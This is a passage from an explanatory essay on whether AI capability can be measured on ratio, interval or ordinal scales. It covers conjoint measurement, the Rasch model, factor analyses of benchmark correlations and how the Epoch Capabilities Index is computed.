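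Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no capability. Without such a zero, an evaluator could just as validly add 10 to every score, turning 2 and 4 into 12 and 14, and the second score would no longer be double the first. Stevens thought psychologists could usefully measure intelligence without defining zero intelligence, and forecasters can probably do the same with capability, as long as they avoid claims about ratios of scores. They can still say that one gain was twice another, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them.

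The ratio of two percentage scores compares results on one test, and treating it as a ratio of capabilities requires a further argument. A model that scores 80% answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 40%, but on an easier test the same two models might score 98% and 90%. The further argument is needed even though counts and probabilities belong to what Stevens later called absolute scales, whose numbers can't be transformed at all.

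The same distinction applies to emergence. A jump in the share of programs that run is a fact about those programs, but a jump in coding capability is well defined only if capability is measured on an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, an increasing function can space the scores of any series of differently ranked models evenly, which removes the jump without changing the models' order.

Comparing averages also requires a scale with equal intervals. Suppose one developer's two models score 1 and 5, and another's score 2 and 3. The first developer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the scores are replaced by their logarithms, which preserve their order, the second developer has the higher average. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores and often got useful results, and he saw little point in forbidding it. But he warned that such averages are wrong to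 the extent that the steps between scores are unequal, which no one can check from the order alone.

### Why a complete order comes first

So far the evaluator has been able to rank every pair of models. Suppose instead that model A solves 80% of maths problems and 60% of coding problems, while model B solves 70% of the maths problems and 75% of the coding problems. If "at least as capable" means at least as good on every task, neither model is at least as capable as the other, because A is worse at coding and B is worse at maths. The relation is incomplete because it leaves this pair unranked.

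Let *f*(A) be the number assigned to A. A single number represents the capability relation if *f*(A) ≥ *f*(B) exactly when A is at least as capable as B. This is impossible if neither A nor B is at least as capable as the other, because any choice of numbers gives *f*(A) ≥ *f*(B) or *f*(B) ≥ *f*(A) and so implies a ranking that does not hold.

If one model is at least as good as another on every task, its average will be at least as high, so an average preserves any ranking that holds across all tasks. But a reader who knows only that B averages 72.5 and A averages 70 cannot conclude that B is better at every task. Rizza calls a mapping that works in both directions a strong homomorphism, and most leaderboard readers probably assume that the average is one.

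A relation can also be complete and still fail. Suppose "more capable" means better on most of three tasks, and the models rank as follows:

- Maths: A, B, C
- Coding: B, C, A
- Translation: C, A, B

Model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two. This relation is not transitive, so one number per model cannot represent it. A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

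Leaderboards that rely on head-to-head comparisons depend heavily on transitivity, the assumption that if model A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. Truong and Koyejo use data from LMArena, where each comparison records which of two models gave the preferred response to the same prompt. The data cover 179 models, which could form 15,931 pairs, but only 3,779 of those pairs were compared directly. The order within each remaining pair has to be inferred from comparisons with other models.

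For a finite set of models, a single number can represent capability if the relation "at least as capable as" is complete and transitive. The evaluator can score each model by counting how many models it is at least as capable as. One model's score is then at least as high as another's exactly when it is at least as capable. This solves the representation problem, but only on an ordinal scale.

### Three ways to restore an order

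The evaluator could report several numbers. If A scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, and B scores 70 in maths and 75 in coding, a reader can compare them on each subject and see exactly what the evaluator observed. However, the separate scores don't rank A and B overall, and a forecaster who wants a single trend line gets two.

She could instead choose a weighting. With equal weights B leads, but A leads if maths counts for more than 60% of the total. No experiment can establish the correct weight in general, although a firm that wants a model mostly for coding could reasonably choose one for itself. The weighting also assumes that points on the two tests are comparable. If she marked coding problems in pairs and gave credit only when both were right, the coding scores would fall to 36% and about 56%, assuming successes are independent. Their order would stay the same, but maths would have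 to count for more than about 67% of the total for A to lead. When scores are only ordinal, a change in marking can therefore change which model has the higher composite score.

The evaluator's last option is to restrict the tasks. If she considers only coding, B is ahead and the order is complete, but her number then represents coding capability, not general capability. She could also keep only the tasks that rank all the models in the same order, but then she has created the agreement by leaving out the tasks that rank them differently. Correlations between benchmarks are the usual evidence for how consistently different tasks rank real models.

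### Equal steps from order alone

Even a complete ranking of models by capability does not show a forecaster how far apart they are. For length, we can establish equal intervals by laying equal rods end to end. The physicist Norman Campbell objected to measuring sensations because nobody could combine them this way. The same objection applies to AI capability, because running two models side by side does not produce a third whose ability is the sum of theirs.

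In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced another method, additive conjoint measurement. It uses two factors that jointly determine an outcome, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume. For AI, the factors could be a model's ability and a task's easiness, and the outcome could be the success rate. The aim is to find a number for each model and each task such that a higher sum of the two always goes with a higher success rate.

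This can produce equal steps in ability. Suppose that A on an easy task and B on a hard one both succeed 50% of the time. Moving from A to B exactly offsets moving from the easy task to the hard one, so the step in ability equals the step in easiness. Now suppose that B on the easy task and C on the hard one both succeed 80% of the time. The step from B to C equals that same step in easiness, so A, B and C are equally spaced. The argument relies only on equal success rates within each pair, so the percentages could be other than 50% and 80%.

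This works only if the success rates fit together in certain ways. Every task must rank the models in the same order, and every model must find the tasks difficult in the same order, which the maths and coding example already violates. A further condition, double cancellation, is less obvious. Here is a table of success rates that satisfies it:

| Model | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
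| A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The condition involves three comparisons:

1. A on the medium task does at least as well as B on the hard one (30% against 20%).
2. B on the easy task does at least as well as C on the medium one (80% against 70%).
3. If both of these hold, A on the easy task must do at least as well as C on the hard one (60% against 40%).

If success rates are ordered by ability plus easiness, the first comparison means A + medium ≥ B + hard, and the second means B + easy ≥ C + medium. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and medium gives A + easy ≥ C + hard.

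Swapping two entries in the table breaks the condition:

| Model | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The first two comparisons still hold, but A now gets 40% on the easy task and C gets 60% on the hard one. The models still rank C, B, A on every task, so an ordinal score would work. But no set of ability and easiness numbers now has sums that match the order of the success rates. Changing the metric to another increasing function of the success rate can't help, because the argument used only order. One possible explanation is that C has acquired something that helps especially with the hard task.

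The first table has an additive representation. Abilities of 0, 2 and 5 for A, B and C, added to easiness values of 0, 4 and 8, put all nine success rates in the right order. Abilities of 0, 3 and 5 also work with the same easiness values. If the developer released the three models a year apart, progress sped up according to the first set of abilities but slowed down according to the second. Luce and Tukey's result requires further technical conditions, which in effect supply enough tasks and models to provide the ties. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* addresses the separate problem of whether a finite table fixes its own scale.

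Adding ability and easiness is also partly a convention. An evaluator could instead raise 2 to the power of each ability and easiness number and multiply the results. The nine success rates would stay in the same order, but equal steps in ability would become equal ratios. Conjoint measurement can therefore justify equal intervals if the evaluator has agreed to combine ability and easiness by adding.

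### The Rasch model

Real success rates contain noise, so a few violations of double cancellation may be due to chance. Ten models and ten tasks give 14,400 three-by-three tables to check, and the original theory provides no way to decide how many violations are too many. Perline, Wright and Wainer also stress in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that passing every check would not prove that an additive representation exists, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

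They recommend a model that Georg Rasch published in 1960, which builds in chance from the start. If θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

P = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds about 73% of the time, and two units higher, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of these predictions, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

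In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals θ − β. Easiness is the negative of difficulty, so this is ability plus easiness, the same additive form as in conjoint measurement. Probabilities that follow the model exactly therefore always satisfy double cancellation.

The model also allows comparisons that do not depend on the choice of questions. If one system has odds of 1 to 1 of answering a question correctly and another has odds of 3 to 1, the second system's odds are three times the first's on every other question too. The number of correct answers then contains all the information about ability, regardless of which questions a system got right. Jo and Wilson point out that this does not hold in item response models that let questions differ in discrimination (how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones). In those models, two systems with equal accuracy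 can receive different abilities.

Perline and colleagues tried both methods on the records of 490 people released on parole, using nine yes-or-no items such as whether the person had a history of drug use. "Ability" here meant roughly the ability to complete parole without a violation. One program searched for the increasing function that made the data most nearly additive, while another assumed Rasch's formula. Their estimates of ability correlated at 0.997. The overall fit to the Rasch model looked fine, and only a closer test showed that the estimated difficulty of six of the nine items varied with the ability of the people being compared.

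Researchers still dispute whether a well-fitting Rasch model amounts to conjoint measurement. Conjoint measurement starts from an observed order, whereas Rasch's formula refers to probabilities that nobody observes directly. Andrew Kyngdon objected that the model therefore has no genuine set of empirical relations to map into numbers. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, but argues that it could in principle. On this view, the answer depends on what counts as an empirical relation, which the paper regards as an unsettled philosophical question.

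AI evaluators may be better placed than psychologists to estimate the probability of success on a single question. Perline and colleagues note that one could do this for a person by asking the same question repeatedly, if the answers were independent, but people remember their earlier answers. An evaluator can reset a language model and ask it the same question 100 times. The success rate still depends on the question's wording and on the settings that control randomness in the model's output. Jo and Wilson warn that rewording a question can shift a model's performance systematically, so repeating one wording 100 times gives a precise estimate of the success rate for that wording only.

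### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008). He argues that psychologists have accepted that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing the idea, and that they hardly recognize it as a hypothesis. The hypothesis could be false even when abilities can be perfectly ordered. Suppose A can add, B can add and multiply, and C can add, multiply and solve equations. C is clearly the most capable and A the least. But learning to multiply and learning to solve equations are different achievements, and there may be no fact about which is the larger step, even though a statistician could fit a Rasch model to their scores on a mixed test and report abilities to two decimal places.

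If a larger model differs from a smaller one by having a new kind of skill, rather than more of the same one, the models could have a definite order but no definite distances between them. This possibility is a particular problem for measuring emergent abilities.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of the objection. They accept that it is relevant to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error, but argue that it largely misses item response models. These models make predictions that can fail, so fitting one at least exposes the assumption that the attribute is a quantity to evidence. They also argue that nobody can test that assumption in isolation, because the model makes several assumptions and a bad fit does not show which is wrong.

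Michell replies that he was criticizing psychologists, not their models, and that conjoint measurement can identify predictions that depend on quantity and not merely on order. He does not reject Rasch's model outright, and *Validity and assessment* quotes him describing it as open to the application of conjoint measurement. He seems to be right that some of the model's predictions go beyond order, since the second table above is perfectly ordered and still fails the test. The test is limited, though, because the first table passes it and still leaves open whether progress sped up or slowed down.

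According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach observed that different thermometer fluids expand unevenly relative to one another. He concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands uniformly until physicists chose one as the standard. If Mach was right, the temperature scale began with a convention about what counts as an equal step, and AI evaluators could adopt one for capability too. They would need to tell readers which convention they chose, because a forecaster using a different one might find that progress had slowed.

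### Declaring the parts of a measurement

Perrier proposes that every measurement claim come with such a statement, in four parts:

1. The empirical system: the things measured and the observed relations between them.
2. The numerical system: the numbers and the relations between them that the evaluator intends to use.
3. The mapping *f* from the first to the second, which must preserve the relations. For an order, *a* is at least as capable as *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*). (Perrier's printed formula has the first relation reversed, which would give weaker systems higher numbers.)
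4. The permitted transformations, meaning every change of number that leaves the empirical content the same.

For the claim that model B is better than model A at arithmetic, the empirical system might be five models, each taking the same 200 sums without tools, with the relation "gets at least as many right". The numerical system is the real numbers with their usual order, and *f* gives each model its number of correct answers. If the evaluator treats these counts only as evidence of which model is better at arithmetic, every strictly increasing transformation of *f* is permitted. The counts can then support the claim that B is better than A, but not a claim that arithmetic ability is improving faster than before.

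To support the second claim, she would have to restrict the permitted transformations to *ax* + *b*. That would require something in the empirical system that fixes the sizes of the gaps, which might be a set of ties between models on easier and harder sums, or an openly stated convention. Filling in the form can't improve her evidence, and she could do it carelessly. But if she declares the relation "at least as good on every task" and a mapping to single numbers, a reader can show that the mapping cannot exist with just one pair of models like the maths and coding pair.

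## Whether AI abilities fall on one dimension

A single score loses information whenever two models are better at different tasks, but it may lose little if most tasks rank the models in nearly the same order. Researchers usually check this by correlating models' scores on different benchmarks.

### What a factor is

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if one score tends to fall as the other rises. An evaluator with 12 benchmarks can compute a correlation for each of the 66 pairs and arrange the results in a square table called the correlation matrix.

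In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlated positively with one another, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. To account for it, he proposed a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*. The equivalent for AI is a general factor, a single underlying variable that accounts for most of the shared variation in benchmark scores.

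Principal component analysis is one of two common ways to look for a single dimension in benchmark scores. It first rescales each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. If three benchmarks all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the eigenvalues are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first component explains two thirds of the variance.

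Factor analysis separates what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. With a single factor *f*, a model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* is

*z*ⱼ = λⱼ*f* + *e*ⱼ

where λⱼ is the benchmark's loading on the factor and *e*ⱼ is anything that affects only that benchmark, such as an odd answer format. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings. In the example with three benchmarks, each loading is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The factor accounts for half of the variance in each benchmark and for all of the variance that the benchmarks share.

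In the same data, one dimension therefore explains 67% of the total variance by principal components, 50% of the total variance by factor analysis, and 100% of the common variance. Researchers who study AI models report all three kinds of percentage, so readers can't compare their figures directly. If there are two or more factors, a statistician can also rotate them, replacing them with mixtures that fit the data equally well but divide the variance differently.

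A factor can explain a high percentage of the variance in scores and still leave large errors. If it explains 80% of the variance on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models. The percentage also depends on which models are in the sample. A benchmark on which every model scores zero has no variance to explain, and an ability that only one model has contributes almost nothing to the correlations.

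### The evidence for a general factor

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models listed on a public repository in March 2024. They removed near-copies, leaving 591, and correlated the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73, whereas tests of human abilities usually correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

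The 66% figure comes from a model with more than one factor. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit four narrower abilities beneath a general one, but this produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one and two factors fitted poorly. They eventually used a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and separate links between three pairs of tests whose scores agreed more closely than the factors predicted. Since they chose this structure after seeing the data, the general factor is better supported than the rest of the structure.

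Ilić and Gignac's choice of tests probably also strengthened the general factor they found. Nine of the 12 tests used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so a model's score on one closely predicted its scores on the other two. The researchers acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks from several fields. The median rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If maths and coding were largely separate abilities, the difference would probably be bigger. But Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task.

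Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind its capability index. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks generally and explained about half of the variance. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

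Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores in this analysis from the five most similar models, which may have affected the components. But the pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and on models that carry out tasks by themselves. It suggests that a developer can move its models along a second dimension by choosing what to work on.

### How many factors to keep

An analysis of 12 benchmarks always produces 12 components, and most of them describe noise. Researchers need a rule for deciding which ones to keep, and different rules give different answers.

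Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis uses a threshold that depends on sample size. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones in the same position. Other rules compare how well models with different numbers of factors fit the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, favors a better fit but penalizes extra parameters.

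Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied several rules for choosing the number of factors to data from 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the thresholds for Kaiser's rule (1) and parallel analysis (1.57), so both gave one factor, but four factors gave the best BIC. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed six benchmarks and only nine models and found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis, with a threshold of 1.92, would not.

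Earlier counts vary even more. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks in 2026. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a threshold for the total variance explained. With 44 benchmarks, an eigenvalue of 1 represents only 2.3% of the variance, so even a minor factor can count.

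The number of factors found also depends on the number of models tested. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used parallel analysis on 4,395 models and 19 tasks and found support for five factors. As a sample grows, the eigenvalues of random data get closer to 1, so smaller factors can exceed them. An evaluator who finds one factor among 96 models may have missed a second that is too weak to detect in a sample of that size.

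An evaluator can also create a factor by adding tests. Suppose nine benchmarks correlate strongly with one another and a tenth is unrelated to them. The tenth forms its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which Kaiser's rule excludes. If the evaluator adds an eleventh benchmark that correlates with the tenth at 0.9 and with nothing else, the two share a component with an eigenvalue of 1.9, and the rule gives an extra factor even though the models have not changed. A count of three or eight factors therefore applies to a particular set of tests, sample of models and stopping rule, and is little evidence of how many abilities AI systems have in general.

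### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the number of dimensions changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, then compared models from the same period on four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, and a set of short programming tasks. The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

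| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization. In the first period, developers mostly trained bigger models of the same kind on more data. Later, he argues, their models began to differ in design, tool use and the amount of computation used for each answer.

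The 64% figure is very weak evidence, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. He could not run parallel analysis on four models and four benchmarks. For the middle period, with seven models, his random data gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. Random data would reach that share more often with only four models, so the 64% doesn't show that the four benchmarks had a common factor. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period, which is impossible on the usual scale. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4, so if the first accounts for 64%, only 1.44 remains for the other three. Correcting for how he computed the variance lowers the second eigenvalue to about 1.41.

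Saturation could cause a similar fall. Models' scores on a saturated benchmark differ only slightly, so the differences depend more on noise, which lowers correlations. The first component would then explain less of the variance even if the models differed in only one ability.

The comparison between the two earlier periods is more informative. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two periods. Parallel analysis supported only one factor in each period. This is some evidence that the general factor weakened during 2024, although the margin of error is wide with only seven models per period.

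Krakauer also argues that models now trade some abilities off against others. He removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. But removing that component would produce roughly this result even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If a model is above its own general level on one benchmark, it has to be below that level on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation has to be −0.25.

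The individual correlations still suggest two loose groups of tasks. The hardest mathematics problems and the science questions remained positively correlated, at 0.59, while school arithmetic and the science questions correlated at −0.80. The negative correlation doesn't show that improving at one group makes a model worse at the other, because all the raw correlations were positive.

### From correlation to a common cause

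A general factor may summarize scores well without being an ability that causes them. Consider four models, released a year apart by a developer with separate teams for maths and translation:

| Model | Maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25 | 18 |
| Year 2 | 35 | 46 |
| Year 3 | 55 | 54 |
| Year 4 | 85 | 82 |

The two scores correlate at 0.96, and the first component explains 98% of the variance. The correlation is this high only because both scores rise by an average of 20 points a year, each with its own ups and downs. Subtracting that trend leaves remainders of 5, −5, −5 and 5 points for maths and −2, 6, −6 and 2 points for translation, and the correlation between these remainders is exactly zero. If the developer closed its translation team, maths scores could keep rising while translation scores stopped, and a forecaster could not have foreseen this from the original correlation.

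The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce Spearman's pattern without any general ability. Suppose that a mind has 100 small, independent skills and that each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5, so a statistician will find a general factor. More generally, if two tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the skills, their correlation is about √(*pq*). This is the product of √*p* and √*q*, which is the correlation that a single factor with those loadings would produce. A statistician therefore can't determine from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

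Language model benchmarks could easily overlap in the abilities they test, because almost all of them require models to understand instructions and give answers in a particular form. Krakauer describes the same distinction in human psychology between psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, and psychological *g*, a supposed cause of it such as Spearman's "mental energy". Thomson could accept psychometric *g* and still reject psychological *g*.

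Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that are good at many things. The difference matters to forecasters because general progress would carry over to a new kind of task in the deep world but might not in the contingent one. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

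*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. An evaluator can compute this average without assuming that a hidden cause called intelligence produces it. But the average depends on how often each kind of task appears in the range, so the evaluator still has to choose how to weight them. A high average also gives a forecaster no reason to expect the model to do well on a task outside the range.

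Researchers have tried to test whether a common trend explains the correlations between benchmarks by removing the trend. For each of his five benchmarks, Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains part of the pattern in his data, whereas it explains all of the pattern in the invented example.

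Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, using the 4,395 models mentioned above and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. For each group, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones. The differences had an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of groups, compared with 0.64 for the raw scores, and parallel analysis supported six factors instead of five. So even among models of the same size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

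Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In his preferred model, which includes size and converts the scores to a logistic scale, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But the largest factor also accounted for 41% in a model that converts the scores and leaves out size, so the conversion alone seems to have split the dominant factor. When Zhu applied a similar conversion to different benchmarks, the first factor's share instead rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

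If bigger or newer models are better at everything because one underlying ability has improved, these adjustments for size or date remove part of that ability. A lower correlation after the adjustment could therefore mean either that a single ability grows with size or that many abilities happen to grow together. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by training a model heavily on one skill and measuring whether unrelated skills improve.

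### When several factors predict better

Zhu's study uses two methods on the same data to test how many dimensions AI abilities fall on. The data come from a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the tests itself, and Zhu saved a copy on 6 July 2026. The copy covered 548 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments, tasks on a computer's command line and customer service at a bank. Zhu calls these economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure something that academic tests do not.

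Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, about an hour before saving the data. The first was that one factor would dominate, and one did, accounting for 74.5% of the common variance when Zhu extracted three factors. The second was that this factor would follow release date and that its share would fall by at least 15 percentage points after adjusting for date. The factor did follow release date, but its share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported a failure. The uncertainty interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the verdict on the size of the fall means little.

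The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment for date. This failed clearly, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But a knowledge test that penalizes invented answers and a set of hard coding tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific also loaded most heavily on that factor, so it was not specifically economic.

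Zhu tested the fourth hypothesis by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and trying to predict its scores from the other 11. One method used only a model's average score on those 11 benchmarks, and the other used its scores on three factors. To avoid leaking information, Zhu divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group's scores using factors and weights estimated from the other four.

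Zhu first used ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The average score alone explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardized units, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would drop from about 9.5 points to 8.7. The gain was about the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and it was larger with four factors than with three.

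Zhu's comparison of the three factors with an average score is fair. Comparing them with the first factor alone, which explained only 11% of the variance, would have made the gain look very large. That factor is a poor substitute for a general index because it covers only one part of the benchmarks' shared variation, which was split among three factors.

The advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. A tree divides models into groups by a series of cut-offs and predicts the average score within each group. With random forests, which average many trees, three factors increased the mean squared error by 0.23, roughly doubling it. With gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, they increased it by 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear result because the linear methods made smaller errors overall. This is reasonable with 96 configurations,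 since tree methods usually need more data and can easily fit noise in three estimated factors. But the evidence for several dimensions still depends on the prediction method.

Linear methods can also make one ability look like several. In this invented example, a single ability determines both scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 3% |
| C | 97% | 10% |
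| D | 99% | 60% |

The two tests rank the models identically, but the correlation between them is only 0.53, because the easy test mostly separates the weak models and the hard test mostly separates the strong ones. Because no straight line predicts one score well from the other, a linear method would fit the scores better with a second factor that distinguishes easy tests from hard ones, even though the models differ in only one ability.

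Curved relationships between the tests may explain part of Zhu's result. When Zhu replaced the scores with ranks, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, which suggests that much of the remaining structure came from curvature. However, tree methods can fit curves, so if curvature were the whole explanation, a tree method using only the average score should have predicted about as well as the linear method with three factors. The better of the two tree methods did worse, with a typical error of 0.49 compared with 0.43 for the linear method. This comparison includes too few models to be conclusive.

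The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because parallel analysis checks whether a second factor is large enough to stand out from noise in 96 configurations, while the prediction test checks whether extra factors reduce errors at all. A one-factor result from parallel analysis therefore doesn't show that one number contains everything useful. The general index may be enough for a rough ranking of models, but a forecaster who wants to predict performance on a particular kind of work will probably do slightly better with several numbers, provided that she checks the improvement on models she did not use to fit them.

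The better predictions do not show that economic work requires a separate ability. Using three factors also improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information is not specific to the economic benchmarks. And whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the 11 used to predict it. Zhu recommends, but did not run, a stricter test that would hide all four at once and predict them from academic tests alone.

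## The unit of a capability score

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with 174. These scores imply that models advanced further from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 only if a point near 170 represents as much ability as a point near 140, which the models' ranking cannot establish.

### How the Epoch index is calculated

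Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or discrimination. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. As in the Rasch model, the expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. But this formula applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and α can differ from one benchmark to another.

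The slope determines how much capability a model must gain to get from a poor score to a good one. ARC-AGI (a set of abstract visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model therefore needs about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this as a trade-off between sensitivity and range. If all the questions are about equally hard, a benchmark is very sensitive to ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wide range but has few questions at any one level. For a model at 174, the formula predicts more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is no longer much use for measuring models near the record.

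Epoch AI doesn't know C, D or α in advance, so it estimates them together from a table of scores. In a simplified case, every slope is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy test. The model's capability then equals the test's difficulty, and the evaluator can set both to 0. A middling model scores 88% on the same test. Since σ(2) is 88%, its capability is 2. The middling model scores 27% on a hard test, and σ(−1) is 27%, so that test's difficulty is 3. A new model that has taken only the hard test scores 50%, so its capability is also 3.

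Because real scores never fit this neatly, Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each quantity, and publishes the average of that range as the model's score. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It does not use release dates or training computation, so the index's steady rise over time is not built into the method. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

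Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the current data, which cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best achievable result as 100%. For example, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers turned out to have errors, so the best achievable score was 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%. This rescaling changes the estimated distances between models, because the formula converts scores into distances.

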